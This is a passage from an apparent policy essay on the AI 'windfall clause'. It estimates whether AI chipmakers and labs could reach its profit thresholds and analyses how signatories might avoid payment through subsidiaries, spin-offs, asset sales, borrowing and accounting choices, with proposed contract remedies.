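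The 5% column is close to the IMF's outlook, whose dollar figures imply growth of about 4.7% a year between 2027 and 2031. According to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), the IMF in October raised its forecast of real growth in 2026 to 3.1%, which is still an ordinary rate. The other columns show what happens if AI greatly speeds up growth.

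Very large firms rarely grow by 30% a year for nine years. Between its 2018 and 2025 financial years, Apple's pre-tax profit grew by 8.9% a year while GWP grew by 4.4%. At those rates Apple would reach 1% of GWP in about 52 years.

Nvidia has grown far faster. Its pre-tax profit rose from $33.8 billion to $84.0 billion and then $141.5 billion in three successive financial years, according to *Income Taxes*, a note to its accounts. In August it forecast that revenue would grow by 70% in the financial year that ends in January 2028, to about $720 billion (Fortune, 2026). At its latest operating margin of 67%, Nvidia would then make an operating profit of about $480 billion, or 0.37% of GWP, which is more than Aramco's share in 2022. If competition halved the margin, the share would be 0.18%.

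Two more years of 70% growth would bring Nvidia's profit to 0.96% of GWP in the year to January 2030, on sales of about $2.1 trillion. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so Nvidia's customers would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year on data centres before paying for electricity or staff. To earn that back, they would need their own customers to spend roughly 2% of world output on AI services every year.

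### What 1% of world output would look like

The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that all the world's corporations together made about $11.5 trillion in profit in 2015, or roughly 15% of GWP. If the proportion is similar today, a firm at the windfall threshold would earn about one-fifteenth of all corporate profit. A firm with profits equal to 10% of GWP would earn about two-thirds, unless total profits had grown at the expense of wages.

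The stock market value of a firm at the threshold would be just as unusual. With GWP at $120 trillion, the firm would earn $1.2 trillion before tax and about $950 billion after tax at 21%. Investors often value large companies at 15 to 25 times annual profit, which would make this one worth $14 trillion to $24 trillion, compared with about $5 trillion for Nvidia.

Share prices can also give a rough idea of how likely investors think a windfall is. Suppose they were certain that Nvidia would reach 1% of GWP in ten years:

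- If GWP grew by 5% a year from $120 trillion, it would be about $195 trillion, and Nvidia's profit would be $1.95 trillion before tax and $1.54 trillion after.
- At 15 to 25 times profit, Nvidia would then be worth $23 trillion to $39 trillion.
- Discounted at 10% a year, that is $9 trillion to $15 trillion today.

Nvidia's actual value is between a third and a little over half of that, so investors can't think the chance is much better than 50%. They probably think it is considerably lower, because Nvidia would be very valuable even without a windfall. If it would be worth $4 trillion today with no prospect of one, the implied chance is between 9% and 20%.

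These figures depend heavily on the discount rate, and investors may be badly overestimating or underestimating AI. Still, investors with a lot of money at stake seem to think a windfall at Nvidia is a serious possibility. For the leading firms, the 1% chance that O'Keefe and colleagues used to calculate the cost of signing now looks too low.

### What the laboratories earn

The windfall clause was written for AI developers, and the leading ones are far below the first threshold. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its filing gives the first detailed look at a leading AI developer's finances. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). More than two-thirds of that revenue came in the second quarter.

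Anthropic nevertheless recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Of this, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of its financing instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Most of these instruments were notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with Anthropic's shares, and under accounting rules that rise counts as a loss for Anthropic. Over the same months, Alphabet reported a profit from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic.

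Without that charge and some others, including share-based pay, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion. At that pace it would earn $3.2 billion a year, or 0.003% of GWP. It would have to earn about 39 times as much to reach the first threshold and 390 times as much to reach the windfall threshold. It would probably need even more than that, because the clause uses accounting profit, which is calculated after deducting share-based pay.

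The outlook is less discouraging when judged by revenue. Anthropic's sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter are equivalent to $46 billion a year. If it eventually kept 40% of its revenue as pre-tax profit, revenue would need to grow about sevenfold for profit to pass 0.1% of GWP, which would take three years if sales doubled annually. Passing 1% would require 68-fold growth, which would take between six and seven years of doubling or four years of tripling. Anthropic's sales have recently grown much faster than either rate, but from a very small base.

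Anthropic's costs will grow too. Tully reports that the company has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and must pay about $441 billion of that whether or not it uses the capacity. That commitment is more than nine times its annualised revenue. The contracts secure scarce computing capacity, which will help if Anthropic keeps gaining customers, but they could wipe out its profits for years if sales stall.

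OpenAI is further behind. In 2024 it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, and late that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the clause, the distributor would have received nothing so far.

### Where the profits of AI are landing

Most of the profit from AI currently goes to companies that sell computing power, above all Nvidia. The table compares recent results at three stages of the business.

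| Stage | Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Cloud computing | Google Cloud, three months to September 2026 | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| AI models | Anthropic, six months to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion (adjusted) | 10% |

Nvidia earned almost a hundred times as much per quarter as Anthropic. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, so nearly all of these earnings came from the AI boom.

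Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are catching up. Alphabet (2026) announced that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 63% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then rose to 82% in the second quarter and 103% in the third. Xinhua reported that Google Cloud's third-quarter operating profit was three times that of a year earlier.

The timing of costs makes Nvidia's lead look bigger than it may turn out to be. Nvidia records its profit when it sells a chip, but the buyer spreads the cost over the several years it uses the chip. During a construction boom, Nvidia therefore reports its profits before buyers record most of their costs. If buyers stopped adding capacity, Nvidia's sales would fall sharply even if people used AI as much as before.

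Nvidia also invests in the industry that buys its chips. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, and it has announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. This funding may just help a growing industry pay for what it needs, but it means Nvidia's sales are not independent evidence of what final customers will pay.

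Some evidence suggests that the laboratories could keep more of the money. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it took in. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. Large customers can also weaken Nvidia's position by designing their own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

The clause's effect depends on whether one company dominates any stage of the business. If three chipmakers, four cloud companies and five laboratories divided $3 trillion of annual profit equally, each would earn $250 billion and owe little more than $1 billion. A single dominant firm at any stage could pass the windfall threshold by earning less than half of that total. This is currently most likely to happen in chips, but the idea of a windfall clause has had little to do with chipmakers.

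### What could produce a windfall

The size of the market is the main reason to take a windfall seriously. Workers receive a little over half of the world's income, or about $62 trillion when GWP is $120 trillion. Suppose AI took over work that now earns a tenth of that, and employers paid the old wages to AI companies instead. If one firm kept a fifth of the $6.2 trillion as profit, its profit would exceed 1% of GWP. Employers would expect to save money by switching, so AI would have to take over more work than this, but far less than all of it.

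A system that could do most kinds of office work would compete for the pay of hundreds of millions of people across many industries, a market no earlier product has had. An oil company can sell only as much as people want to burn, and a phone maker can sell each person only so many phones.

That would also favour concentration. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that when a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company gains by working in many fields. A firm that handles both insurance claims and legal documents could use its experience with each to improve the other, which a specialist in either could not do. They add that if skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might instead produce many monopolies, each confined to its own industry. Perhaps none of them would be big enough to owe much.

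A short lead might be enough for a firm to reach the thresholds if AI speeds up AI research. The leading firm could use its best model to build the next one, so its lead would grow instead of fading as rivals copied it. It could also keep its strongest system for itself and use it to enter other industries, earning the profits of a drug company and a bank as well as those of a software supplier. This is the most likely way for a laboratory to overtake the chipmakers, and if it happened quickly, there would be little warning from share prices.

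### What could prevent one

Competition could hold profits down even if AI replaced much labour. Serving one more customer with an existing model costs little beyond the computing, so rivals with similar models can undercut each other until the price is close to that cost. An AI that replaced a lawyer earning $200,000 a year might then sell for $2,000 a year, and customers would keep most of the gain.

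Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen this pressure. If an open-weight model can do a job six months after the best private model, the private model's owner can charge a high price for that job for only about six months. After that, customers will pay extra only for what a newer private model does better. That extra could still be large for work where small differences matter, such as designing drugs, but would be close to nothing for routine correspondence.

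Computing costs also take up much of laboratories' revenue. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter. Such spending limits laboratories' profits more than the chance of a windfall, because the money becomes revenue for their suppliers. It would prevent a windfall only if competition also held down suppliers' profits, so that the money went to electricity, land and wages.

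A company that took one dollar in fifteen of the world's corporate profits would also be an obvious target for competition authorities and special taxes. Breaking it into four equal parts would leave each with profits of 0.25% of GWP and cut the total owed under the clause from $10.8 billion to $7.2 billion. For a company with profits of 2% of GWP, the same break-up would cut the total from $250.8 billion to $19.2 billion.

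Historical evidence supports doubts that firms will reach the thresholds. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

The calculation below applies that idea to a firm whose profit comes entirely from new output. If it keeps a fixed share of whatever AI adds to a $120 trillion world economy, GWP must reach the following levels before the firm crosses each threshold:

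| Share of the new output that the firm keeps | GWP when profit reaches 1% | GWP when profit reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never |
| 2.2% | $220 trillion | Never |
| 5% | $150 trillion | Never |
| 10% | $133 trillion | Never |
| 20% | $126 trillion | $240 trillion |

At Nordhaus's figure, a firm could cross the windfall threshold only if AI made the world economy grow by more than four-fifths and the firm collected everything that innovators normally share. A firm that kept 1% or less of the value it created could never cross the threshold, because each extra dollar of profit would come with at least $100 of extra GWP.

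Nordhaus's estimate probably makes a windfall seem less likely than it is, because it averages over many innovations and includes the long period after rivals have copied them. An innovator can keep much more of the value in the first years, and the clause applies to each year's profits separately. A firm can also take over income that already exists. If AI replaces a worker and the employer pays the AI company half the old salary, the AI company's profit rises without any increase in GWP.

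Nvidia's 67% margin shows that a company can keep a large share of its revenue as profit, at least for a few years. But customers may gain much more from the chips than they pay for them, so Nvidia's profit may be a much smaller share of the value the chips create.

### Whether 10% means half the world's revenue

O'Keefe and colleagues reasoned that a firm with profits equal to 10% of GWP would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world, even at a generous 20% margin.

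The comparison is mistaken because GWP counts only *value added*, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, rather than total revenue. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $4. Their combined revenue is $7, but they add only $4 to GWP, the price of the bread.

Total revenue across the whole economy is roughly twice value added, so with GWP at $120 trillion, the world's firms take in about $240 trillion. A firm that made $12 trillion in profit at a 20% margin would have $60 trillion of revenue, which is half of GWP but only about a quarter of all revenue.

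A margin of 20% is also too low a ceiling. At Nvidia's margin of 67%, the firm would need $18 trillion of revenue, or about 7.5% of the world's total. The windfall threshold, a profit of $1.2 trillion, requires $6 trillion of revenue at a margin of 20% but only $1.8 trillion at 67%. That is about two and a half times both the revenue Nvidia's forecast implies for the year to January 2028 and the annual sales of Walmart, the world's largest retailer.

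A sounder test of the 10% threshold compares the firm's value added with world output, which is also measured as value added. A firm's value added includes its profit, the wages it pays and the wear on its equipment, so a firm with $12 trillion of profit must produce more than a tenth of world output. That is more than Germany and Japan produce together. Reaching the 50% bracket is therefore less absurd than the 2020 report suggests, but it would still require one company to produce more than almost any country does.

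### A judgment on each threshold

Several firms have passed the 0.1% threshold, and some of them will very probably stay above it for the next decade unless AI spending collapses and oil prices fall at the same time. It is less certain that a company that mainly develops AI models will join them. Anthropic is more likely than not to do so by 2032 if its sales keep at least doubling for another three years and it can raise its margin well above 10% while paying for the computing it has ordered.

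A reasonable estimate is that some firm has about a one in four chance of reaching the 1% threshold in at least one year by 2036. That is somewhat higher than share prices seem to imply for Nvidia alone, because Alphabet, Microsoft or one of the AI laboratories could also reach it. People and businesses would have to spend several trillion dollars a year on AI and find it worth the price, one firm would have to keep control of an essential part of the supply, and governments would have to refrain from breaking that firm up. The estimate would be considerably lower if a second or third supplier made chips as good as Nvidia's, and higher if a laboratory moved well ahead of its rivals and kept its best system to itself.

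The chance that any firm will ever make a profit of 10% of GWP is perhaps a few percent. A firm that kept a tenth or less of what AI added to the economy would never reach that level on new output alone, however fast the economy grew. It would have to take over a large part of the income that now goes to workers and other companies, without facing a serious competitor or a government able to tax it or break it up.

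## Moving profit on paper: accounts, subsidiaries and asset sales

A signatory in the 20% bracket saves $20 billion for every $100 billion it removes from its measured profit. It could do this without changing its business by recording the profit in another company's accounts, in another year or under another name. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues worried about "contractual loopholes or strategic accounting practices". The 2020 report addresses three schemes: assigning profit to related companies, paying it out as dividends and selling the AI.

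A firm would not avoid the clause by booking profit in a tax haven such as Bermuda, the most familiar kind of corporate tax avoidance. Doing so can cut a company's tax because each country taxes separately, but the clause counts profit wherever the firm earns it.

### Subsidiaries and the companies above them

A signatory could let a subsidiary own its best model and collect the revenue. If the clause covered only the signatory's own accounts, that profit would not count. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the clause to every subsidiary and measure profit from consolidated accounts, in which dealings inside the group cancel out. If the parent charges its subsidiary $500 billion for a licence, the parent's income offsets the subsidiary's expense, and the group's profit stays the same.

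Consolidation covers the companies a signatory controls, but not the signatory's parent. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind's British company. If only the British company signed, consolidation would cover it and anything it owned. Alphabet could pay it slightly more than its costs for a model that earned Google $1 trillion a year, and the British company would owe little or nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the parent sign. They note that lenders often get a parent to guarantee its subsidiary's debts, but that a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debts is harder to enforce, because the subsidiary has no control over the parent. Getting the parent's signature is simple if the laboratory already has a parent when it signs. But an independent laboratory may be bought years after signing, and the buyer will not be a party to the contract unless the contract made its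 signature a condition of the sale.

Minority stakes create a different gap. A company normally consolidates a business it controls, which usually means owning more than half the votes, and records only its own share of the profit from a large stake below that. Take a joint venture that earns $2.4 trillion when GWP is $120 trillion, and a signatory with no other income:

| Signatory's stake | Profit counted | Payment |
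|---|---|---|
| 51%, consolidated | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |
| 49%, own share only | $1.176 trillion | $10.6 billion |

The 51% owner saves $240 billion a year by selling 2% of the shares. The payment schedule avoids such jumps, but the accounting rules create one. The 51% owner could also fairly complain that it pays more than a fifth of its own share of the profit while the other owners pay nothing. Large minority stakes are common in AI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and it does not consolidate OpenAI's results.

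Counting only the signatory's share at every level of ownership would remove the jump, but the 51% owner would then owe just $15.6 billion. A better rule would require any venture that uses the signatory's technology to sign the clause itself, with a credit so that nobody pays twice on the same profit.

Consolidation also misses companies whose only link is a shared owner, since no accounting rule combines their results on that basis alone. If a founder controls two firms and only one has signed, the signatory can let the other use its model at cost. The contract could treat the firms as affiliates and require them to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But unrelated companies rarely buy the world's most capable model, so there would be few comparable sales to help settle a dispute over the price.

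### Splitting the company

A firm with a profit of 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP. Two separate firms with 1% each owe 0.018% between them. The table divides $2.4 trillion of profit equally among different numbers of companies:

| Separate companies | Profit of each | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | $21.6 billion |
| 10 | $240 billion | $12.0 billion |
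| 20 | $120 billion | Nothing |

Each new company gets its own untaxed first slice and its own wide band at 1%, so splitting a firm means more of its profit is charged at the lowest rates. Splitting would gain nothing under a flat rate with no exemption. A charge of 10.45% on every dollar, for example, would take $250.8 billion from one firm or $125.4 billion from each of its two halves. The exemption and the low starting rate reduce the burden on smaller firms, but any schedule with these features also rewards splitting.

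If the signatory divided its profit among subsidiaries, consolidated accounts would add it back together. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the contract could define profit as the sum of what the parent and all its subsidiaries earn. The owners can get around both rules with a *spin-off*, in which a company moves part of its business into a new company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The shareholders still own the same businesses, but neither company controls the other, so their accounts stay separate.

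In the example, the owners would gain from such a split unless it destroyed more than about $231 billion of profit a year. Spin-offs are also too common to look suspicious. General Electric spun off its healthcare business in 2023 and its energy business in 2024, and investors generally approved. An AI company could truthfully say that its chip division would sell more chips if it no longer competed with its customers.

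The contract could require every spun-off company to sign. This would be necessary but not enough, because two signatories at 1% would still owe only $21.6 billion. The contract would also have to base a single bill on their combined profits and divide it between them. In the example, each would then owe $125.4 billion.

It is harder to say when to stop adding the two companies' profits together. After twenty years they might have different owners and compete with each other, yet one company's success would still increase what the other owed. A limit of ten years seems reasonable, though a patient board could wait it out. If a competition authority ordered the break-up, a joint bill would be hard to justify, because the companies would be much less powerful than before, and reducing that power is part of the clause's purpose.

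If the distributor held shares in the signatory, it would receive shares in the new company like every other shareholder, and nobody would need to decide whether the spin-off was artificial.

### Spreading profit over several years

A firm also owes less if it spreads its profit evenly over time, because a single very good year pushes more of the profit into the higher brackets. The 2020 report offers no specific remedy. An obvious one is to charge each firm on its average profit over several years, so that it gains little by moving profit between years.

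Averaging works by giving every firm with uneven profits the lower bill, including firms that never manipulated anything. It also delays the money. The table follows a firm whose profit was 0.4% and then 0.8% of GWP, after which it doubles twice more and collapses:

| Year | Profit share of GWP | Owed on that year's profit | Three-year average | Owed on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | $154.8 billion | 0.93% | $10.0 billion |
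| 2 | 3.2% | $538.8 billion | 1.87% | $218.8 billion |
| 3 | 0% | Nothing | 1.60% | $154.8 billion |

In the first two years, when AI may be displacing workers fastest, the distributor gets a third of what it would get under annual charging. In the third year, the firm owes $154.8 billion but has no profit to pay it from, so the clause loses one of the main advantages of a profit trigger.

A better version would charge the firm each year on that year's profit, calculate the average after three years and credit any excess against later bills. The money would then arrive on time, and a firm with no profit would have no new bill. A firm whose windfall had ended might never use its credit, so some incentive to smooth profits would remain. In 1939 the economist William Vickrey proposed a more thorough solution for income tax: averaging over a taxpayer's whole life and charging interest on deferred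 tax. But a company might last a century, and probably neither side would accept an averaging period longer than three to five years.

### Selling the technology

A signatory might sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this would be a bad deal for the signatory, because the sale price is itself profit covered by the clause. Directors who sold for less than the technology was worth to the firm as a whole would breach their duty to shareholders.

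The illustrative schedule makes the argument even stronger. Suppose the technology earns $2.4 trillion a year forever, which is worth $24 trillion at a 10% discount rate. If the firm keeps it, the firm owes $250.8 billion a year, and the owners' remaining profits are worth about $21.5 trillion today. If the firm sells it for $24 trillion in cash, all the profit is counted in one year, and half of it falls in the 50% bracket. The firm then owes $8.17 trillion and the owners keep $15.8 trillion. A buyer would have to offer about $35 trillion to make the sale worthwhile, and the distributor would then receive a very large payment.

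So a signatory has little reason to sell for cash once the profits are visible. The danger is an earlier sale, while outsiders still think the technology is worth little. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* gives an example in which a majority shareholder privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon. The shareholder pushes the company to exchange the unit for shares in a second company that has not signed the clause, and to distribute those shares to its own shareholders.

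For example, if outsiders value the unit at $60 billion and the second company is worth $1 billion, the signatory's shareholders own about 98% of the second company after the exchange. If the signatory has no other profit, even a $60 billion gain on the sale leaves it below the first threshold, so it owes nothing. Nobody owes anything under the clause even if the unit later earns $2.4 trillion a year.

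O'Keefe and colleagues rely on directors being unwilling to sell too cheaply. This safeguard doesn't work here because a low price costs the shareholders almost nothing when they own nearly all of the buyer.

According to the student, the distributor could get an English court to reverse the deal only by proving what the unit was worth on the day of transfer, that this was enough to trigger the clause, that the developer broke its obligations deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts will disregard a sham company set up to avoid a contract, but it is much harder to persuade them to disregard a real business with its own staff and customers. The English rule against defrauding creditors applies only if the seller received significantly less than it gave, and $60 billion was the market's genuine estimate of the unit's value.

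American law is somewhat more helpful. The model statute that O'Keefe and colleagues cite covers any transfer made with actual intent to hinder a creditor, even if the debt arises after the transfer. The distributor would still have to prove that the directors had that intent, and a buyer who paid a fair price in good faith has a defence.

Mergers raise a similar problem. If a signatory merges into another company, Delaware law passes its obligations to the surviving company. Buyers of large companies usually avoid this by keeping the acquired company as a separate subsidiary, which leaves only the subsidiary bound. The buyer can then build the next generation of models in its own laboratories and let the subsidiary's products fade, leaving the distributor with a valid claim on a shrinking business.

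General duties of good faith are an unreliable safeguard. American law reads such a duty into every contract, but English courts seldom do. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a companion post by the same student, reports that the Court of Appeal had considered an express good-faith clause only once in the previous decade and had interpreted it very narrowly. The student recommends adding specific prohibitions, such as a ban on exchanging intellectual property for shares without giving the distributor a day's notice. Notice matters because a company can transfer software instantly, and a court can't block a sale that has already happened.

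A day is very little time to value an AI system and get before a judge. Drafters could borrow a stronger rule from bond contracts, which often let a borrower merge or sell substantially all its assets only if the successor takes on the debt. A windfall clause could likewise forbid the sale or exclusive licensing of a leading model to anyone who has not signed the clause. This would make the technology harder to sell, which would hurt a young company long before any windfall. Still, it would be the most valuable single addition to the 2020 design, because it would cover early sales, share exchanges and purchases of the whole company if drafted broadly enough.

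### Dividends and debt

Paying dividends does not reduce profit, because a company calculates its profit before distributing it. But the firm could empty its bank account before the distributor can collect. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that Delaware companies must pay dividends out of *surplus*, which is roughly what remains after subtracting debts and the company's stated capital from its assets, and that a payment due under the clause counts as a debt. They found that, as an exception, a company without a surplus can sometimes pay "nimble dividends" out of recent profits. The contract should forbid these until the firm has paid the distributor. English companies may make distributions only out of profits, and the student sees no serious problem there either.

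The answer is sound once a payment is due. Before then it offers less protection than it seems to, because a company need not record a remote future debt and a firm with a windfall has an enormous surplus. A company worth $14 trillion could owe the distributor $250 billion and still pay its shareholders $5 trillion without breaking any rule. This does no harm while the business keeps earning, but the distributor might not be paid if the owners have also moved the business elsewhere, which is another reason to restrict sales of the technology.

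Borrowing to pay the dividend is more effective, and the 2020 report omits it. Interest payments reduce pre-tax profit. If a firm with $2.4 trillion of annual profit borrows $5 trillion at 6% and gives the money to its shareholders, it pays $300 billion a year in interest. Its profit falls to $2.1 trillion, and its payment under the clause falls by $60 billion. The shareholders could even be the lenders, in which case they would receive as interest what they used to receive as dividends.

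To limit this practice, tax rules in the United States and the European Union generally cap the interest a large company can deduct at about 30% of a measure of its earnings. A windfall clause could disallow deductions for interest paid to shareholders and their affiliates, and cap deductions for other interest.

### Choices inside the accounts

Even a company with no subsidiaries or unusual debts has some say over its reported profit, because accounts contain estimates. Three kinds matter most here:

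- A *provision* is an expense recorded now for a cost expected later, such as losing a lawsuit. A firm that expects to pay between $20 billion and $80 billion has some room to choose.
- A *write-down* reduces the recorded value of an asset that has lost value, and the reduction counts as a loss. A firm might decide that last year's chips are nearly worthless.
- Revenue timing determines which year a sale belongs to. If a customer pays $300 billion for three years of service and later upgrades, the firm must judge how much it has delivered so far.

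Firms also estimate how long their equipment will last. In 2023 Alphabet began to spread the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. In 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Both changes were legal and had plausible reasons.

Such choices mostly move profit between years. Suppose a firm in the 20% bracket buys $600 billion of chips and spreads the cost over three years instead of six. Its profit is $100 billion lower in each of the first three years and $100 billion higher in each of the next three. It saves $60 billion in the first three years and pays it back in the next three, so it gains only the use of the money, worth about $12 billion at a 10% return. If its profit has dropped into the 1% bracket by then, it pays back only $3 billion. A firm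 that expects its windfall to be brief therefore has the strongest incentive to do this.

O'Keefe and colleagues left accounting methods for later work. A contract could fix the main estimates in advance, for example by giving all computing equipment a five-year life, but no list would cover every provision and write-down a company might need.

### What companies did when reported profit cost them money

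From 1987 to 1989, the United States gave some large companies an incentive similar to a windfall clause's. Those that paid little ordinary tax could owe a minimum tax based partly on book income, the profit they reported to shareholders. Each extra dollar of book income above taxable income cost an affected firm 10 cents, a rate between the clause's 1% and 20%.

Early research suggested that firms responded strongly. Dhaliwal and Wang, in *The effect of book income adjustment in the 1986 alternative minimum tax*, compared companies likely to face the tax with others and concluded that the first group had shifted items between years to reduce it. Four other papers also reported that firms had lowered their earnings. Choi, Gramlich and Thomas (2001), in *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management*, re-examined all five studies, found possible biases in how the studies chose companies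 and measured manipulation, and called the question unresolved.

Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, identified an error in earlier research, which had picked out exposed firms by their low tax rates before the reform. A firm with an unusually low rate in one period tends to have a more normal one later, whatever the law does. As its rate rises, the gap between its book and taxable income shrinks, which looks like avoidance. Richmond followed 845 companies from 1981 to 1992 and measured how much the gap shrank after the same selection in earlier years, when there was no such tax to avoid. After subtracting that shrinkage, Richmond found no sign of avoidance.

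The result is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in reported profit when the share a firm keeps changes by 1%. Richmond's estimate is −0.03, with a range from −0.63 to 0.56. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 1.65, close to the 1.7 implied by the work of Dhaliwal and Wang. An elasticity of 1.7 means that a 10% tax cuts reported profit by about 16%. At 0.56, the top of Richmond's range, the cut is under 6%.

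These estimates are a rough guide to how much profit the firm with $2.4 trillion of profit and a marginal rate of 20% would hide under the clause. At Richmond's central estimate, it would hide nothing. At the top of the range, it would hide about $280 billion and save $56 billion. At the older estimate, it would save about $150 billion.

Richmond explains the result by the other reasons firms have for reporting high profits, especially pleasing investors. Some companies have even paid extra tax on profits they had invented. There was suggestive evidence of more avoidance where managers had less pay tied to performance, or where profits were so far from a target that a little more made no difference. Avoidance may therefore be more likely at AI companies whose founders control the votes and don't need to impress investors. The median company in the sample was also small, with about $600 million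 of assets in 2018 dollars, whereas a firm that can save $56 billion a year can afford far better advice.

Two well-known studies found that firms manipulated their reported profits for political reasons. Jennifer Jones (1991) examined 23 American firms in five industries during government investigations into whether imports were hurting them. Low profits strengthened the case for tariffs or quotas. Jones estimated each firm's normal accounting adjustments from its sales and equipment, and found that the actual adjustments lowered profit by more than this in the year of the investigation. Jerry Han and Shiing-wu Wang (1998) studied oil companies after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when petrol prices jumped and politicians accused the industry of profiteering. Companies that stood to gain from the higher prices made adjustments that lowered their reported quarterly profits.

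These methods count any unexplained adjustment as deliberate, so some of what they detect may be real bad news, especially at firms that were losing sales to imports. The findings needn't conflict with Richmond's. The import investigation lasted about a year and the public anger over petrol prices a few months, and a company can understate its profit for that long and report the difference afterwards. Because the clause applies every year, the difference would eventually be counted. Temporary understatement would save a company the most in a single extraordinary year, which is also when averaging profits across years would help most.

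Auditors limit these choices to different degrees. *Auditors Influence On Earnings Management*, a study of 72 life insurers between 1984 and 1989, found that profit-lowering adjustments varied significantly with the audit firm, and that the auditors with the largest market share seemed to allow their clients the most discretion. A distributor would be wise to insist on a say in choosing the auditor, or on a second audit paid for by the signatory.

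Since 2023 the United States has again taxed book income, with a 15% minimum for corporations whose adjusted profits average more than $1 billion over three years. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the tax to reach only about 150 companies a year, too few for a comparison as broad as Richmond's. But one case suggests that a change in the definition of profit can save a company more than clever accounting. Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, had warned that unrealized gains might expose it to the tax. In September 2025 the Treasury allowed companies to exclude such gains, and Strategy announced that it no longer expected to owe anything on them.

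### Borrowing from international tax rules

The drafters of a windfall clause would not have to start from nothing. The global minimum tax, negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. It begins with the profit in the parent's consolidated accounts and makes a standard list of corrections. Several of its rules address gaps described above:

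| Problem | Rule in the global minimum tax |
|---|---|
| A private owner publishes no consolidated accounts | The rules treat the group as if it had prepared them |
| A group owns exactly half of a joint venture and does not consolidate it | The rules cover ventures in which the parent holds at least 50% |
| A group shrinks for one year to avoid the tax | A group is covered if its revenue reached €750 million in two of the previous four years |
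| A group splits into separate companies | Each new group faces its own revenue test |

The minimum tax's rule on splitting is much weaker than a windfall clause would need, but this does less harm because the minimum rate is the same for every group above €750 million. A very large group therefore gains nothing by splitting into two that are both still above that threshold. Under the windfall clause's rising rates, the same split would save $229 billion.

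A separate draft treaty, published in 2023, would let countries tax part of the profits of companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and profit margins above 10%. It includes a rule against artificially splitting up a group to get below the revenue threshold. That is closer to what a windfall clause requires, although proving that a spin-off like General Electric's was artificial would be as hard as it is under any other law.

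Neither set of rules currently puts much pressure on American AI companies. In January 2026 the negotiating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the parts of the minimum tax that let other countries tax their worldwide profits, though a country can still top up the tax on profits earned within its own borders. The 2023 treaty cannot take effect without the United States, which has not ratified it.

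A signatory and a distributor could still copy the definitions into their contract, but the distributor would lack the powers that make them work. A tax authority can demand documents, impose penalties and rewrite a rule when companies find a way around it. A distributor would have only the rights the signatory had granted it in advance, perhaps decades earlier. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, which would help the distributor stay in court against a much richer opponent. The distributor would also need the right to inspect the signatory's books, and an independent arbitrator with authority to add back profit that the signatory had moved mainly to avoid paying.

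## Never earning the profit: prices, reinvestment and pay

A signatory can also reduce its payment by earning less profit, whether by spending more, charging less or paying its staff more. Unlike schemes that only move profit between accounts, these choices cost the owners money, because each dollar of profit given up reduces the payment by only the marginal rate. The owners gain only if the dollar buys them something worth more than 99 cents in the 1% bracket, 80 cents in the 20% bracket or 50 cents in the 50% bracket. The benefit must also not become profit that the clause charges later.

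Corporate tax makes these choices cheaper. If a firm pays 21% tax and cannot deduct its clause payment, a dollar of extra spending costs its owners 78, 59 or 29 cents, depending on which of the three brackets its profit falls in, compared with 79 cents without a clause.

### Why the best price stays the same

Suppose a firm sells an AI service that costs $200 a year per customer to run. Each $100 off the yearly price attracts another 200 million customers. With GWP at $120 trillion, three possible prices give these results:

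| Yearly price | Customers | Profit | Owed | Left for the owners, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 2.4 billion | $1,440 billion | $58.8 billion | $1,381.2 billion |
| $1,100 | 1.8 billion | $1,620 billion | $94.8 billion | $1,525.2 billion |
| $1,400 | 1.2 billion | $1,440 billion | $58.8 billion | $1,381.2 billion |

The owners do best at a price of $1,100, with or without the clause. The schedule always lets them keep part of any extra profit, so they keep the most money at the price that produces the most profit.

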